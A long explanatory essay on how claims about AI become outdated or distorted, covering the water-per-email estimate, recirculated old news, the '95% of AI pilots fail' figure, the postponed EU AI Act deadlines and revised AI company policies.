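Ren had also mentioned Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A later paper by Ren's team put this model's energy use at 17 Wh for 500 words, or 5.1 Wh for 150. GPT-4 was rumoured to have 1.8 trillion parameters, about 26 times as many, and multiplying 5.1 Wh by 26 gives 133 Wh. The numbers fit well, but this is still Masley's inference, not an account from Ren.

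If the reconstruction is right, Masley sees four errors in it:

- The leak behind the 1.8 trillion figure also described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the parameters work on each piece of text. About 280 billion would have been active, so GPT-4 would need about 4 times Llama's energy instead of 26. This error is a factor of about 6.
- Ren's team assumed that a response twice as long takes nearly twice the energy. Tests on a similar model suggest an increase of about 25%, which makes the estimate 1.5 times too high.
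- The energy measurements came from a research setup. A Microsoft paper from a year later found that such setups can overstate real energy use by 4 to 20 times.
- The Post seems to have applied an estimate for 100 to 200 words to a 100-word email, which adds another factor of 1.5.

These multiply to between 54 and 270, which would put a GPT-4 email at 0.5 to 2.6 Wh. Masley accepts that the errors aren't fully independent. The first error also depends on a leak that OpenAI has never confirmed, although Ren's parameter count came from the same leak.

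Ren is less to blame for the third of the four errors, because correcting it depends on a paper that probably didn't exist in September 2024. The other three together inflated the estimate by a factor of 13.5, and correcting them would have brought it down to about 10 Wh, or 38 ml of water.

Some measurements support a figure of that size. In the March 2025 revision of their paper, Li and colleagues cite about 10 Wh per medium-sized request for Llama-3-70B and 16 Wh for Falcon-180B, which is about as large as GPT-3. At 3.69 litres per kWh, these come to 37 and 59 ml. So Ren had good reason to think in 2024 that 4 Wh was too low for a large model, but these measurements are far below 140 Wh. That figure also looks too high because the servers that ran GPT-4 drew about 10 kW. At that rate, one email would occupy a whole server for 50 seconds, but in practice each server handles many prompts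 at once.

The GPT-3 figure was reasonably well supported in 2023, but it became outdated when people applied it to "AI" in general. The GPT-4 figure was probably several times too high on the evidence available when the Post printed it, and it has become less accurate since. Only OpenAI has the data to determine how far off it is.

### Local water is a separate question

None of this shows that data centres' water use is harmless. Masley and Ren also disagree about this, and Ren is more worried. In *The AI Water Issue Is Fake*, Masley argues that AI is "barely using any water" nationally, locally or personally, though he accepts that individual sites can strain local systems. He estimates that it takes 200 to 1,000 prompts to raise an average person's water use and emissions by 1%.

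Ren is mostly concerned about water demand in particular places and on particular days. *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* (Ren, 2026), a set of slides for Vermont legislators, points out that the United States has no "national reservoir". Most data centres draw on municipal systems, many of them small. In Newton County, Georgia, a new data centre's request for 6 million gallons a day was more than the county could supply. Averages can hide this kind of strain. Ren estimated that a planned data centre in Wisconsin, described as "zero-water", would need 30 times as much water on its peak day as on an average one.

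US data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water for cooling in 2023, less than 1% of the country's total consumption, according to Nautilus. That figure excludes the water that power plants use to supply their electricity. According to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026), Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici of Harvard's school of public health treat the two uses as separate problems. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told Undark that there is no nationwide crisis in the near term, but that building in places already short of water will be "a big problem".

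Even if each prompt uses little water, a data centre can use a lot in one town. The Google site that used the most water in 2024, in Iowa, consumed about 2.7 million gallons (10 million litres) a day. At 0.26 ml each, that would be enough for 39 billion median Gemini prompts a day, almost five for every person alive. The site clearly does much more than answer chat prompts, and the local water system has to supply all of the water it uses.

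Local figures have also been wrong, in one case by much more than the disputed bottle figure. In the book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. Hao (2025) published a correction on 17 December 2025, after Masley questioned the number. A Chilean government document had labelled the residents' water use as litres when the figures were in cubic metres, which are 1,000 litres each.

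The mistake could have been caught, because reading the document's figure as litres implied that each of Cerrillos's 88,000 residents used about 58 litres a year, or less than a glass of water a day for drinking, cooking and washing combined. With the unit corrected, the residents used about 5.10 billion litres in 2019, and the data centre could have used 5.33 billion, or 1.045 times as much.

That ratio is based on Google drawing the permitted maximum of 169 litres a second all year. Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, puts the ratio at 0.22. Hao kept the maximum because there is no agreed reduction to apply for a site that doesn't exist yet, and because companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked to raise the limit at its three data centres in Aragon, Spain, by 48%. Hao wrote that the data centre "could use" more water than the population,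 which is fair if readers notice the "could".

Unlike the bottle claim, the thousandfold figure was never true, so it isn't an outdated claim. But the plans behind it have also changed. Google halted the Cerrillos project in 2024, after a court ordered the company to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer. *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* (Belaich, 2026) reported in October that Google was switching a data centre in Chile from water to air cooling. Because of these changes, even a correct figure for water use at a Chilean site now needs to include its date.

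Hao corrected a second passage in the book, which had stated that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. That projection comes from the same paper as the first bottle estimate, but it is for withdrawal, meaning water taken from a source even if most of it goes back. The paper's projection for consumption is about eleven times smaller.

### Why the bottle lasted

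The bottle of water stayed the same while the amount of AI use it stood for changed. It first stood for 20 to 50 questions and answers with GPT-3, then for "a conversation", and then for one email with GPT-4. A bottle is easier to picture than a figure like 140 Wh, but its use in every version makes the claim harder to check. Someone who looks for the source of the email figure can easily find the 2023 paper, see a 500 ml bottle in it, and conclude that the claim holds up. In an article on how to judge such numbers, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, traced the popular claim about casual ChatGPT use to that paper.

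Most versions of the claim also lack a date. "ChatGPT uses a bottle of water per email" doesn't name a model, and OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT several times without changing the product's name. Publishers also have some reason to leave the date out. When Fadilpasic (2026) returned to the subject in June 2026 with *ChatGPT Just Writing An Email Is Consuming Far More Water*, the technology site BGR tagged the article "Evergreen", a publishing term for stories meant to stay relevant.

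Ren's change of mind has been hard to find for people who start from the number, because it became public through an email that Masley shared and a few interviews. Hao, by contrast, published her correction on its own page, with the new wording and the calculations behind it, and sent the changes to her publisher. The GPT-4 estimate was never in the paper, so it cannot be corrected there. In May 2026, Fortune's article still gave 519 ml per email, with a note at the bottom that an earlier version had appeared in September 2024, but no correction.

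## How old articles, figures and rumours return

The bottle-of-water claim kept circulating because writers repeated it in new articles. Old claims can also return without new articles, when people start sharing a years-old link on social media again. Researchers have studied both patterns, but mostly in politics and health, so applying their findings to AI news takes some guesswork.

### Old links that look new

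In early February 2014, many people shared a year-old Gawker item suggesting that New York City might get 30 inches of snow that weekend. *When old stories go viral* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2014) reports that at least one reader wondered whether friends' flights home would be cancelled. Gawker's editors saw the traffic and put the item in their morning list of links without noticing its age. They took it out when a commenter pointed out the mistake, but didn't publish a correction.

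Websites tend to promote whatever readers are clicking on, so a few people who misread a date can push an old article onto a homepage, where many more will mistake it for news.

In another of CJR's cases, a friend of the writer said Black Friday was getting further out of hand each year, citing a Walmart worker whom a crowd had trampled to death. The death was in 2008, five years earlier. A 2024 article about AI failing at maths could mislead people in the same way if someone shared it now as evidence that AI has stopped improving.

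Readers can easily miss an article's date because it often isn't shown. Before the 2020 US election, editors at The New York Times noticed a 1987 story spreading on Facebook with the headline "BIDEN WITHDRAWS BID FOR PRESIDENT IN WAKE OF FUROR". Facebook's link previews showed the headline but not the date, the journalism institute Poynter (2022) reported, and an editor had to add "FROM 1987:" by hand. Headlines about AI are just as easy to misread. Wolf's July 2025 headline, "FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics", would look like current news in a preview without a date.

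People also miss dates that are in plain view. *Beware the 'ghost stories' from the past* (Withey, 2018) describes how old articles came back at The Independent, where Withey worked on the social media desk. Small accounts share an old piece first, usually in a reply, to make a point or give background. Larger accounts and forums then pick it up with less context, or with the wrong context. When Nikki Haley resigned as US ambassador to the United Nations in 2018, for example, people posted a year-old article about a US vote on a death penalty resolution as if the vote had just happened. The articles clearly showed when they were published.

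Peter Adams of the News Literacy Project, which teaches people to judge news, told CJR that a constant stream of small items encourages readers to assume that everything in it is recent. His explanation is plausible, but these accounts are all anecdotes from journalists, so they show that old articles come back without showing how often it happens.

### Deliberate reuse

On 23 March 2019, a Twitter account called "The Football Babe" announced "Bombings, Shootings Rock Paris". There was no attack in Paris that day. The Daily Beast reported that the link led to a genuine article about the November 2015 attacks.

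The security company Recorded Future found the tweet by looking for terrorist attacks that appeared only on social media. Its data had 177,000 references to the real attack, most of them in mainstream media, and 19 to the supposed one. Recorded Future's *The Discovery of Fishwrap* explains how the company then found a network of accounts. Its analysts started with about a dozen that were clearly presenting old terror news as new. An algorithm then searched for accounts with the same links, hashtags and topics, and found more than a thousand, some of which probably belonged to innocent people who had reposted something.

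To narrow down the accounts, the analysts compared their posting times and where their links led. They found 215 accounts whose posts almost all linked through one of ten link-shortening services, which ran the same code and tracked who clicked. According to CyberScoop, the short links hid the original addresses and made the headlines look current. One batch of accounts was active from May to October 2018, and another took over a few weeks later.

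Twitter suspended some of the accounts but left many alone. Recorded Future thinks this is because a link to an old but real article doesn't clearly break any rule. A moderator who only checks whether an article is accurate will find nothing wrong with it.

Recorded Future never learned who ran the operation. It suspected a state or a political organisation, because the network had lasted almost a year and cost money to run. The company's counts for the ten link services add up to about 138,000 mentions, but it had no data on how many people read the posts or believed them. It also sells the kind of software used to find the operation, so it had a reason to want the operation to look important.

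Ordinary users do something similar with accurate reporting, and there is better evidence about them. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Goel, Green and colleagues (2025) used a panel of 1.6 million US Twitter users matched to voter records. They collected about 420,000 articles from 2,400 outlets, each shared by at least 20 of these users between May 2018 and November 2021. They used ratings by the company NewsGuard to identify outlets that regularly publish false content, which they call fake news outlets.

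They counted how many people had shared both a particular fake news article and a particular article from a reliable outlet, and adjusted for how popular each article was. Articles from reliable outlets that scored in the top 1% formed the "co-shared" group, and articles from the same outlets that fell outside the top 5% formed the control group. Software reduced every text to short statements of who does what to whom, such as "vaccine kill people". It then checked which of these statements also appeared repeatedly in fake news, or in claims that fact-checkers had rated false.

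The average co-shared article contained 0.94 of these potentially misleading statements, compared with 0.58 for the average control article. Right-leaning articles contained more of them, which explains part of the difference, but co-shared articles still had about 1.24 times the odds of containing one after Goel and colleagues controlled for the audience's partisanship. They treat the 0.58 as background noise, since software of this kind will find some overlap in almost any news article. That leaves a modest effect of about one extra statement for every three articles. But co-shared articles were also shared more widely than fake news, by about 121 users each on average, compared with 58 for each fake article.

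Only some of this reuse involves old articles. Goel and colleagues examined 20 co-shared articles from liberal-leaning outlets, nine about vaccines and 11 about voter fraud. Three predated the study period: a 2017 NPR report on polio vaccine strains, a 2015 PBS report on a chicken vaccine, and a 2012 New York Times article about faulty postal ballots. Among users who shared misinformation about voter fraud, the 2012 article was the most popular Times article on the subject.

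Some people who shared these articles acknowledged that they were old. One introduced the Times article as a "FLASHBACK" to 2012, and another called the polio report a two-year-old article that was "still relevant", so neither would have learned anything new from a date label.

Goel and colleagues did not measure what readers believed, and apart from small checks they did not analyse what users wrote when sharing an article. In one check, only 3 of 100 tweets shared a mainstream article to criticise it. The software processes one sentence at a time, so an article that describes a false claim and rebuts it in the next sentence still counts as containing it. It is an open question whether people who want AI to look weak or dangerous pick out old test results in this way.

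### Rumours that come back

Rumours can return without being tied to a particular article. *The diffusion of misinformation on social media* (Shin, Jian, Driscoll and Bar, 2018) tracked 17 political rumours on Twitter for 13 months around the 2012 US presidential election. Eleven of the 13 false rumours came back repeatedly, and none of the four true ones did. The false rumours came back 3.31 times on average. About half of the tweets about a true rumour came on a single day, compared with 19% for a false one.

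When the false rumours returned, people had often added new details or a trending hashtag, and the stories tended to be more exaggerated. The rumours surged around Election Day and then stopped abruptly, which suggests that campaigning kept them going.

Four true rumours are too few to support a general rule. Even if half of all true rumours came back, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none in a sample of four did.

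Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter*, tested whether stories return, using 1.9 million tweets from 2016 to 2022 about 123 stories rated by the fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact. They counted a day as a peak if it had more tweets about a story than any other day within a week of it, and at least a tenth as many as the story's busiest day. Sixty of the stories peaked only once, so they never came back.

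Whether a story was false did not by itself predict how many peaks it had (p = 0.29). Ambiguity was a better predictor. Stories rated between true and false came back more often than clearly true or clearly false ones, and "mostly false" stories had the most peaks. Falsehood also had an effect when the model included both factors, but the effect disappeared in several checks. Even the best model explained less than 7% of the variation, so most of what brings a story back is still unknown.

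This is relevant to outdated claims about AI because they are also partly true. Someone who checks one can find a respectable source that once supported it. That may make the claim more likely to return than an outright invention, although Kauk and colleagues did not look at outdated claims separately.

### Citation chains

A claim can also gain authority when each writer cites the last. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) studied this in research on inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the muscles. Greenberg mapped every English-language paper in PubMed that addressed this belief, and found 242 papers and 675 citations. Because papers cite papers that cite other papers, those citations formed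 220,553 separate paths supporting the belief.

Greenberg identified three ways the citations gave the belief more authority than the data justified. Authors cited the papers that supported the belief and neglected those that weakened it (citation bias). Papers with no data on the question repeated the claim, which made it seem to have much more support (amplification). Some authors cited a hypothesis as established fact (invention).

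None of this requires anyone to lie. A writer who trusts the previous paper, and leaves out one qualification, is enough.

### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

The same distortions affected one of the best-known figures about AI in business. On 18 August 2025, Fortune (2025) covered *The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025*, a report by the MIT Media Lab's NANDA project. According to Fortune, about 5% of companies' AI pilot programmes led to rapid revenue growth, and most of the rest had little or no measurable effect on profits. Inc. magazine's headline was "MIT Reveals That 95 Percent of AI Pilots Fail", one of several that Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) collected.

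NANDA's researchers applied the 5% figure to organisations, pilots and tools, which are different things to count. In their summary they wrote that 95% of organisations were getting zero return and that 5% of integrated pilots were extracting millions in value. Further on, they wrote that 5% of custom enterprise AI tools reach production. The other tools have not necessarily failed.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, went through the report in April 2026. He found that 80% of the surveyed companies had never piloted a custom AI tool. Among those that had, a quarter reported success within six months, by a demanding standard. This seems to be where the 5% comes from:

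share that piloted × share of those that succeeded = 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05

The other 95% would then be the 80% of companies that never ran a pilot and the 15% that ran one without reporting success. Among companies that ran a pilot, the failure rate would be 75%, and that would count pilots that only needed more than six months as failures.

The sample was also small. According to Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals GenAI Divide* (2025), the researchers reviewed more than 300 public AI projects between January and June 2025, held 52 interviews and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences. If the percentages describe 52 organisations, about ten of them ran a pilot and two or three succeeded. Three successes in ten would be consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%.

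So the headline was wrong from the start, and it is now also out of date because the fieldwork ended before GPT-5 came out.

Few people could check the figure at first. Tim Sanders recalls in *Why to be Skeptical of the MIT Report Headlines* that the report could not be found when Fortune's story appeared, and that academics were still asking for a copy days later. However, Virtualization Review's article, dated the day after Fortune's, mentioned a copy on the code-sharing site GitHub, so the report was available but hard to find.

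Some writers got their information from other coverage instead, as a mismatch in the numbers shows. Fortune described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, while Virtualization Review gave the figures as 52 and 153. *95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing*, in the newsletter OODA Loop, repeats Fortune's numbers in Fortune's words. This is amplification in Greenberg's sense, because the article added a source but no data.

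The meaning also changed. "No measurable effect on profits" became "fail", and *Dodge the collision of lofty AI vision and failed integration*, a blog post from the software company SAS, turned the figure from a small survey about the first half of 2025 into a general forecast that 95% of AI projects "will fail". The headlines also left out the contrary finding that employees at the surveyed companies widely used tools like ChatGPT for their work.

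Fortune's follow-up, *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), noted that the NANDA project might benefit if companies concluded that current AI methods don't work and that they needed its protocols. Fortune saw no sign that NANDA had skewed the survey. The description of 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *'95% of AI Pilots Fail'* (2026) accuses the researchers of torturing the results to fit their story. The incentive doesn't prove that they meant to mislead, and a loosely worded summary of a small survey could have produced the same figure.

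The figure was still in use in 2026. In January, the blog cobazpost (2026) reported that it kept appearing in speeches and board meetings, rarely with a footnote and often as "MIT" research. In April, Wiblin called it one of the most enduring statistics in the argument that AI is overhyped. Both criticise the figure, but neither counted how often people quote it, so it is unclear whether the criticism has made it less common.

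A version that would not go out of date might read, "In a small survey in the first half of 2025, about 5% of companies reported success with a custom AI tool, and 80% had not tried one." That wording is much duller, which may be part of why the outdated version keeps circulating.

### Sharing notices and date labels

The main countermeasures target old links. In June 2020, Facebook announced that anyone who clicked the share button on an article more than 90 days old would see a message asking whether they wanted to continue. Facebook's John Hegeman said internal research had found that an article's age helps people decide "what to read, trust, and share". Abril (2020) reported this reasoning in *Facebook tackles a persistent problem*, but the announcement came before there could be any results, so it is unclear whether the notice led many people to decide against sharing.

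After the Christchurch mosque shootings in March 2019, far-right Facebook pages shared a five-year-old Guardian story about the bombing of a church in Pakistan without mentioning its date. In April the Guardian began to put the date in bright yellow on link previews for news stories more than six months old. In October 2020 the New York Times began automatically labelling previews of stories more than a year old. Canada's Globe and Mail puts a banner on the articles themselves after six months.

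The evidence that these labels work comes from the newsrooms that introduced them. Chris Moran of The Guardian told Poynter that the yellow labels essentially solved the problem overnight, and that the paper had not since seen a misleading surge of Facebook traffic to an old article. Anna Dubenko of the Times said the labels had not discouraged people from clicking, as some colleagues had feared. Moran could see his paper's traffic, so his account is some evidence. But there was no comparison group, and traffic figures can't show whether people who wanted an old story shared one from an outlet without labels instead, or what readers believed.

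The notices also appear late for claims about AI. The table shows how many claims would already be out of date when each notice first appears, again assuming that they expire at a constant rate.

| Notice appears after | Claims with a 12-month half-life | "Best model" claims (mean life 53 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (Facebook) | 16% expired | 82% expired |
| 6 months (The Guardian, Globe and Mail) | 29% expired | 97% expired |
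| 1 year (The New York Times) | 50% expired | over 99% expired |

A shorter threshold would catch more of these claims but would label almost everything. Moran worried about this even at six months, because readers who see a date on every link may stop noticing it. A separate threshold for technology news could avoid the problem, though none of these outlets described having one.

Some articles are also exempt from labelling. The Globe and Mail uses keywords to keep its banner off explainers and other "evergreen" pieces, and The Guardian labels only news stories. Many general statements about AI, such as how much water it uses or what it can't do, appear in explainers. A system like the Globe and Mail's could well leave BGR's "Evergreen" article about ChatGPT and water unlabelled for as long as it stays online.

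Date labels also don't help with citation chains, because they show the article's date, not the figure's. A new article that repeats the bottle-of-water claim therefore looks current. A speech that quotes the 95% figure has no label, and a chatbot that answers from an old page may leave out the date.

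## Laws and company policies that change after they are reported

An article's date gives a rough idea of how far to trust its claims about what AI can do, because older test results are more likely to be out of date. The date is a much poorer guide to claims about laws and company rules. On 27 July 2026, a new regulation postponed the European Union's strictest AI rules, which had been due to start on 2 August. Articles that gave the old start date became outdated that day, whether they were published in July 2024 or the day before.

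The formula for the stale share assumes that claims expire at a steady rate, but claims about policy don't. Claims about a rule stay current until a document changes it, and then nearly all of them are outdated. This should make them easier to check, because readers can look up the text and changes are often announced long in advance. But the new document usually changes only part of the old one, so a short summary can be partly right both before and after the change.

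### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses people for loans, and safety components in regulated products such as medical devices.

Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, but the standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. Only one of the standards had come out by October 2026. The missed deadlines led the European Commission to propose postponing the high-risk duties on 19 November 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also cites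 slow preparations by national governments as a reason for the delay. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start.

The table is based mainly on a comparison by the law firm Cooley.

| Rule | Date in the 2024 text | Date after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | same |
| Duties of companies that make general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | same |
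| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | same |
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | same |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-made child abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems that stand alone | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
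| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

By early December 2026, every rule in the table applied except the two sets of high-risk duties.

### "In force" and "paused"

Some coverage after the change treated the high-risk duties as already in force. The clearest examples come from small websites. On 24 August, Mills (2026) published *EU AI Act's €35M Fines Hit Unprepared Firms August 2, 2026* with a summary for search results and link previews in which "full enforcement for high-risk systems" had begun on 2 August. The article gives the postponed dates further down, where readers who saw only the preview would miss them. Mills also wrote that the Act had entered into force "over 18 months ago", although nearly 25 months had passed. This suggests that the background paragraph was written in early 2026 and reused without revision.

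On 3 September, Duman (2026) promised in *EU AI Act Compliance for Startups* to explain "What Changes on August 2, 2026", a month after that date. The page summary offers founders a checklist for the August deadline. On 29 November, Mills (2026) gave the correct date for the high-risk rules in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, but wrote that the transparency rules "still activate" on 2 August, although they had taken effect nearly four months earlier.

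The Washington Examiner, an established outlet, made the opposite error in the headline and opening of an article written after the change, treating the whole Act as suspended. The headline of *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* continues "Then it hit pause", and the article begins by describing the new regulation as one "whose only real purpose" was to postpone another law, the AI Act. The next sentences correctly limit the delay to high-risk systems. Parts of the Act had applied since February 2025, others started on schedule six days after the postponement, and the same regulation added new bans and gave the Commission's AI Office more power.

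The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned organisations on 31 July not to be misled by headlines containing the word "delayed".

People had also been talking about a pause long before the regulation. According to the think tank CEPA, Sweden's Ulf Kristersson was the first EU leader to ask for one, in mid-2025. Someone who remembered that debate could easily mistake the 2026 delay for the pause Kristersson wanted.

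A third mistake was to report the change before it became law. When the Commission published its proposal in November 2025, Euronews (2025) ran the headline that the Commission "delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027". The Commission can only propose such a delay, and the August 2026 date remained law for another eight months. Parliament and the EU's governments did alter the proposal, for example by keeping a requirement to register certain systems, which the Commission had wanted to drop. The delay then passed, so the headline's claim was roughly true by the end of July, although the last high-risk duties start in 2028.

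The Act's wording is easy to misread. An EU regulation enters into force on one date and its duties apply from others, so "the AI Act is in force" has been true since August 2024, even though nobody has to follow some of its rules yet. The amended article on dates, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, still gives the general start date, "It shall apply from 2 August 2026", and lists the exceptions below it. A reader who checks the official text but stops at that sentence will conclude that all the rules already apply.

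Accurate headlines were still possible. On 2 August, El Español's *El AI Act entra en una nueva fase* (2026) stated in its headline that some obligations were changing that day and that others had been delayed until 2028. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) avoided the problem by limiting its headline to AI models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) covered what would start and what would wait in about 300 words.

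Specialists also made mistakes:

- The European Parliament's research service dates the adoption of the new regulation to 29 May 2026. The European Union's official text gives 16 June for Parliament and 29 June for the Council.
- Cooley lists a 2030 deadline for high-risk systems used by public authorities as a postponement from 2026. The 2030 date was already in the 2024 text.
- The unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* assures readers that nothing already in force was rolled back. But the regulation did soften one duty that had applied since February 2025. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy, only to take measures to support it.

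These are small errors in otherwise careful summaries, and the people who made them had the text in front of them.

It is not known how common the larger errors are. The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, thinks most boardroom briefings confuse which rules are active and which are delayed, and the unofficial guide describes most guidance as out of date. Neither gives a count, and both gain readers if other sources are wrong. The examples here show only that both errors were in print weeks or months after the change.

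The effects also depend on the error. A small company that believes the high-risk rules already apply may spend money early or drop a product. A company that believes the Act is on hold may run a chatbot without telling users that it is AI, which has been illegal since August. For the public, reports that the rules are "in force" make AI in hiring and lending look more tightly regulated than it is, while reports that they are "paused" make AI in general look less regulated. The errors are unlikely to cancel out, since different people will have read different headlines.

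### An old rule reported as new

In early November 2025, a rumour spread that ChatGPT had stopped giving legal and medical advice. The prediction market Kalshi posted this claim on X and later deleted the post. A more detailed version, which the news channel Nexta helped to spread, added that ChatGPT would stop naming medicines, giving doses and suggesting investments.

The rumour was based on a real document, a new version of OpenAI's usage policies published on 29 October. These are the rules that people agree to follow when they use OpenAI's products. Among other things, they prohibit "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

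The previous version already had almost the same rule. It prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional, and it required people to disclose that they had used AI. The October version merged several sets of rules, shortened this passage and removed the mentions of financial advice and disclosure from it. The wording therefore became looser on those two points, although people had rumoured that it became stricter.

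Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on health, replied on X that the story was "not true" and that the model's behaviour "remains unchanged". OpenAI had an obvious interest in denying the story, but anyone could compare the old and new policy texts. The Verge did so on 3 November and reached the same conclusion about the rules. The texts cannot settle whether ChatGPT's answers changed, because they cover only what users may do with it. Asking it a medical question would have been a better way to check its answers.

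The claim that ChatGPT had stopped giving advice was false from the start, so it wasn't outdated. But people who believed it mistook a long-standing rule for a new one, as Cooley did with the 2030 deadline. Looking up the source doesn't catch this kind of error. Anyone who opened OpenAI's policy that week would have found the sentence about legal and medical advice under a date only days old, and could reasonably have taken it as confirmation. They would have had to check the previous version to see that the rule wasn't new.

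### Pledges that companies revised

Companies can rewrite voluntary commitments whenever they like, without the public procedure required to change a law. The original promise often gets far more publicity than the revision.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of risk for AI models, with safety measures for each, and committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. This pledge became one of the best-known commitments in the industry. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer includes the pledge in its original form. TIME reported that the company now promised to delay development only if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief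 science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to bind the company alone while its competitors raced ahead. The new version also committed Anthropic to publish more about the risks of its models.

As with the AI Act, people can now get this wrong in two ways. The claim "Anthropic will stop training if its safety measures aren't ready" was a fair summary in 2023, but since February 2026 it has overstated how constrained the company is. The claim "Anthropic has scrapped its safety policy" is too broad, because the policy still exists and a narrower commitment to delay has replaced the original commitment.

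TIME summarised the old pledge as a promise never to train a system unless Anthropic could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. The 2023 policy was a little weaker than that, because it tied the pause to a list of procedures that the company had written itself. Version 3.0 therefore looks like a bigger change when compared with TIME's summary than when compared with the 2023 policy.

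In June 2018, after employees protested against Google's work on a Pentagon project, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. They listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. On 4 February 2025, Google published new principles that replaced the list with a general commitment to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

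The claim that Google has promised not to build AI for weapons has been out of date since February 2025. The broader claim that Google had promised not to work with the military was never true, because Pichai wrote in 2018 that the company would keep working with armed forces in other areas.

The 2018 announcement stayed online after the change. Wired reported that Google had added a note at the top to explain that it had updated the principles and where to find the latest ones. The note helps, but it doesn't mention weapons. Anyone who skims past it will find the old list under the chief executive's name on Google's own website, a source readers have good reason to trust.

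Outdated claims about policies that companies have since loosened make those companies look safer or more restrained than their current rules require. A loosened policy doesn't show that a company behaves worse than before, because the company may keep to a promise it has withdrawn or break one that is still on its website.

### What change logs and archives can show

To sort out either the ChatGPT rumour or the confusion over the AI Act, readers need to compare two versions of a text, which they can do only if both are available.

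Changes to EU law are fairly easy to trace. The Official Journal prints every amendment as a separate act, and the EU's legal database keeps a consolidated text for each stage of a law, with the date in its reference number. The version of the AI Act that includes the July changes is 02024R1689-20260727, for 27 July 2026. Lawyers also publish redlines, which mark the differences in colour. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, dated 30 July 2026, prints the whole Act with additions in green and deletions in red. A reader could use it to check Cooley's 2030 deadline in about a minute, since a date that was already in the Act would be in neither colour.

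Copies elsewhere are less reliable. An unofficial page called *EU AI Act* still shows the article on dates as it read before July, and nothing in the text shows that it has been superseded. The page advises readers to consult official sources, but they have no particular reason to do so when the wording looks official.

Pages that are updated in place cause a different problem. The Parliament research service's timeline has a 2025 document number but is marked as last updated in October 2026. Anyone who cited it in 2025 for the August 2026 deadline now has a reference that leads to different dates. New readers get current information, but the update makes earlier authors look careless and hides the fact that the rule changed.

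Companies vary in how much they record about policy changes. Anthropic numbers and dates the versions of its scaling policy, so a reader can tell which one an article refers to. OpenAI keeps a dated list of changes under its usage policies. In the entry for 29 October 2025, it correctly explained that the update created one set of rules for all OpenAI products, but it didn't reproduce the old wording or mention that the rule on professional advice was an old one. A sentence explaining this might have prevented much of the rumour.

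A change log can also be accurate but omit important changes. On 10 January 2024 OpenAI rewrote its usage policies and removed a ban on use for "military and warfare" purposes, although it kept a ban on developing weapons. In its change log, OpenAI said the update made the policies clearer and more specific to each service. The Intercept reported the removal two days later. Readers who relied on the log would have known about the update but not that the ban on military use had been removed.

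Companies sometimes change a policy page without noting the change. In early 2025 Anthropic removed from its website a list of voluntary safety commitments that it had made with the Biden administration in 2023. No note explained the edit, so the obvious conclusion for outsiders was that Anthropic had dropped its promises. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' policies, spotted the deletion, and TechCrunch reported it on 5 March. Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section to its website showing how it was meeting them.

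Outside archives are the main way to trace edits like these. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated copies of web pages, so anyone can compare the wording before and after a change. But it saves most pages only occasionally, so the copies may show that a sentence disappeared between two dates weeks apart, but not the exact day. It never saves some pages, and site owners can ask it to exclude theirs. The copies also don't show why a company made a change.

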